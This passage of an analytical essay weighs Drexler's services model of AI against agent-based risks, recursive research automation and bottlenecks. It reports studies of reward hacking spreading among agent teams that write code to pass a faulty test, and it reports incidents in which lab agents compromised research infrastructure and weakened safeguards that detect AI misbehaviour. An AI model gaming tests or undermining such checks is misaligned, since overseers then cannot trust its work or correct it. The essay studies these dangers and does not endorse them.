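Economic pressure, the last source on Drexler's list, bears on the premise in the essay's final footnote that powerful agents add little value. A LessWrong commenter disputed the same premise, which also appears in the 2019 report. The commenter argued that AI services might do everything the productive economy needs but would not satisfy someone who just wants more money. That person would pay a great deal for an agent that earns money in any way it can, with little or no supervision.

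In the discussion of Barnett's post, another commenter sketched how Drexler might respond. An agent told to make money would either try a standard strategy and fail, because a million other agents were trying the same one, or put the money in an index fund. Only owners with a private advantage would do better, and they would oversee the system themselves.

This is a good reason to doubt that such agents would make most owners rich, but it is a weaker reason to expect few of them, because plenty of people buy lottery tickets despite the poor odds. An agent can also make money by fraud. The commenter who sketched the reply worried about this, since nobody knows whether banks' defences will improve as fast as criminals' methods.

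In the military version of the objection, a single agent that keeps the whole battlefield in view might react faster and more coherently than a collection of services that pass plans back and forth. Sceptics answered that armies would not accept a weapon that rewrites itself after testing, and would prefer swarms of cheap drones. But an agent can be fast and coherent without rewriting itself, so the first reply does not answer the objection.

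Speed is a difficulty for Drexler because his alternative depends on stopping for human decisions. In the 2025 article he proposes a "Structured Agency Architecture", modelled on how large organizations work. Some AI systems draft plans and others evaluate them. People choose a plan, other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and still others check the results. Every human decision takes time, and a rival who skips it saves that time. The proposal looks much stronger where hours don't matter, as in designing a power station.

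### Cheating that spreads through a pool

By 2026, developers were deploying large teams of agents that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how such teams behave. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

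One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that listed teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's parameters were the same throughout. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

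Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

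The networks provide the kind of observation that Barnett said was missing in 2023. All the agents ran the same model, but at any moment some were cheating and others were not, so identical parameters did not make them a single agent. Bad behaviour spread among them even though they were not a single agent.

The agents also did not need a lasting shared goal. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating did carry over within a single conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% also cheated on the next one, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%. The agents seem to have learned from their surroundings that cheating was allowed and how to do it. Permission alone seems to have a large effect.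 When lone agents read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read this.

This means testing each model in Drexler's pool of resources separately is not enough. Adding a checking stage, as his architecture does, may not be enough either. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submitted code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw it there went on to cheat. The reviewer kept bad code out of the accepted work, but other agents could still read it. An obvious next step would be to remove rejected code from the shared record.

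Warnings also reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label.

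## Recursive improvement without a self

In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler writes that self-improvement only seems exotic when people imagine "the AI" doing it to its "self". He expanded on this remark in his 2025 essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, which contrasts an old idea of how AI could improve AI with how he thinks it happens.

The old idea involves a single agent.

1. Developers build an agent that is about as good at AI research as they are.
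2. The agent examines its own design and rewrites part of it.
3. The rewritten agent is a better researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner.
4. The cycle repeats inside the same agent until it far surpasses people.

Drexler's alternative involves many tools and many people.

1. Someone automates a routine part of AI research. Researchers in deep learning once had to derive by hand the mathematics for adjusting each new type of network, until software such as Theano did it for them.
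2. Researchers can now afford projects that used to be too laborious, so they attempt more of them.
3. Some of these projects produce better tools, including AI systems that write code, choose training settings or search for new network designs.
4. Researchers link the tools into longer automated workflows, and the next round goes faster.

Recursive improvement doesn't require any system to modify itself. A language model can help write the training code for its successor, a different model, while its own weights stay fixed.

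In section 1 of the 2019 report, Drexler accepts Good's idea that an accelerating feedback process could produce an intelligence explosion, and he calls research automation the most direct path to such a process. He reasons that if advances in AI can eventually automate every human task, they can automate every task in AI research. A self-rewriting agent would be a less direct path, because its builders would need all the same research abilities and would also have to combine them in one autonomous system. He expects feedback to tighten as automation spreads, at a pace with "no obvious limits".

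The deduction is valid, but its premise is that AI can automate everything. It also doesn't establish how long this will take or how much progress the automated research will produce.

### Chollet and Kelly

Drexler complains that people who think an intelligence explosion requires a self-improving agent become sceptical and complacent. He cites two essays from 2017, by the AI researcher François Chollet and the technology writer Kevin Kelly.

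In "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, so nobody can raise it without limit by improving a brain alone. Most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions outside individual brains. Civilization does improve itself, since science produces better instruments for doing science. Yet Chollet thought scientific progress had stayed roughly linear while the number of scientists grew exponentially. Discoveries become harder, coordination takes more effort, and when one part of the system speeds up, other parts hold it back.

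Kelly (2017) argued that fears of a superhuman AI takeover rest on five assumptions that lack evidence. He objected that intelligence has many dimensions, that neither human nor artificial minds are general-purpose, and that imitating human thought in another medium will be expensive. He also saw no reason to think that intelligence can grow without limit, or that it is enough to solve most problems. Experiments take time, so a machine could not produce working nuclear fusion in a day by thinking about old results.

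Drexler agrees with much of this. His task space also has many dimensions, and his network of people and tools resembles Chollet's self-improving civilization. But he thinks specialized systems can greatly accelerate research, including research into automating more research, without ever forming an all-purpose mind.

The charge of complacency fits Kelly better than Chollet. Kelly's doubts about general-purpose minds matter much less if many narrow systems can do the work together, although his point about slow experiments still holds. Chollet had already considered a distributed process and expected steady progress from it. Drexler's reply that AI can automate research tasks does not address Chollet's evidence that an enormous increase in research effort had brought no acceleration.

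### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the project would take 20 days, which is only 5 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then

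$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The limits are as follows.

| Share of the work that takes no time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Drexler writes in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them "would mean a revolution". The table supports this. If a project consists of ten tasks that take ten days each, automating the first makes the project about 1.1 times as fast. Automating the ninth also saves ten days, but it doubles the speed from 5 times the original to 10 times. Automation could therefore proceed steadily for years with modest results and then have very large ones.

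The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Researchers who can run experiments with almost no effort may run many more and spend less time choosing between them, which would raise the limit. But they also need chips, and writing the code faster does not shorten a month-long training run. Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that AI progress would double if researchers' labour became about five times faster. It disputes an estimate from Anthropic which implied that labour would have to become around forty times faster.

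### The record of 2026

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. To produce the ratings, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator rated them. Outside raters might well have been stricter, but lenient rating is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

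If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the whole would be only 1.35 times faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and found a larger effect. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly because AI was helping researchers do their work. This matches Drexler's description of human labour amplified across many tasks.

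OpenAI's figures show that its agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

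The hardest part to automate may be deciding what to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from 2026, describes a test in which Claude made a small training program run about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would do next. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

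Drexler's picture of many specialized tools fits this record less well. At Anthropic, versions of one general model write code, review it, run experiments and rate how much of the work they lead. They are still separate copies doing separate tasks, so Drexler can reasonably deny that they form a self.

Anthropic also still defines the end point, recursive self-improvement, as a single AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This is closer to Drexler's view than it sounds, because building a successor is different from rewriting oneself, and Anthropic expects a "virtual lab" of AI systems to do the work. The main difference is that people direct the research in the process Drexler describes, but not at Anthropic's end point.

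### Feedback and diminishing returns

Chollet objected that research keeps getting harder. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could more than offset this difficulty. They imagined AI systems that can do all the research needed to improve AI software, on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles.

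In the simplest version, let *R* be all the research done so far and *S* the efficiency of the software. In suitable units,

$$S = R^{\,r} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = S$$

The second equation holds because AI does all the research, so the pace of research is proportional to the software's efficiency. If *r* is 1, the software doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and if *r* is 0.8, about 19% more.

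Eth and Davidson concluded from past software progress that *r* could well be above 1, though the evidence was uncertain. They thought time-consuming experiments and long training runs would slow an explosion but might not prevent it. The history Chollet cites is inconclusive, because progress that looks like steady steps may consist of doublings. If software doubled more often than total research did, *r* was above 1. But the model leaves out human bottlenecks, so it describes what might happen after AI can do all the research and is of little use for understanding the years before.

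Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, expects the opposite in *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that a runaway process needs a closed loop in which each round improves the next by more, without losing efficiency to friction. He expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving one measurement, he says, but building a leading model means balancing many. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Similar models have similar ideas, and while a researcher can direct three or four agents, few people could think of useful work for 300 every day. He also expects company leaders to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

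Lambert recalls that AutoML, software that automates choices such as training settings, was heavily hyped during his doctorate but never changed his job. Drexler counts AutoML among the tools that are accelerating research. Both can be right, since AutoML removes only one bottleneck. METR's estimate fits either Lambert's view or an explosion, because Lambert expected a big step in 2026. A doubled pace could be a one-time gain from new tools or the start of a feedback process. If feedback has begun, the next doubling should come sooner.

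### Whether people can manage it

Drexler wrote in 2019 that AI development without a self-improving agent could be both extremely fast and "readily controlled". He reasoned that the fast loop is in basic research, which produces algorithms and training methods, while the applications that affect the world are outside it. Researchers could let the loop run and supervise the applications carefully.

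An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports part of this. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company says it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. People could intervene because they controlled the machines. But the compromise began inside the research process, where Drexler expected little trouble. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI also disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour by AI.

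A distributed process can also be harder to slow down. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, those models' share of the computing power in the training runs it analysed fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction may still have been worthwhile if Astra was the main danger, but it hardly reduced the total amount of training.

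Another problem follows from the bottleneck calculation, which is that companies have more reason to skip human review as AI speeds up other work. Suppose review takes 5 of a project's 100 days. Before AI speeds anything up, skipping review makes the project about 5% faster. Once AI has cut 80 days of other work to nothing, skipping the same review shortens the project from 20 days to 15, which makes it 33% faster. The incentive becomes much stronger even though the review hasn't changed, and no AI needs to want less supervision. Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck.

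People may also remain formally in charge of work they no longer understand. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and pass roughly the 50 most serious to people. This may be a sensible use of human attention, but it depends on the automated checks correctly identifying the most serious transcripts. Anthropic worries that rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

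Competition makes each of these problems harder to fix. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let less cautious companies catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Competition can therefore push a company to go faster than it thinks wise, even if it sees the danger and controls all its own systems.

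Drexler warned in 2019 that misuse, failures and economic disruption were likely to arrive sooner than people expected, and that extreme risks could too. In a footnote to *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he addresses the fear that today's network of tools will collapse into one powerful, wilful agent. He writes that people are working hard to prevent this, and that their effort is "probably adequate".
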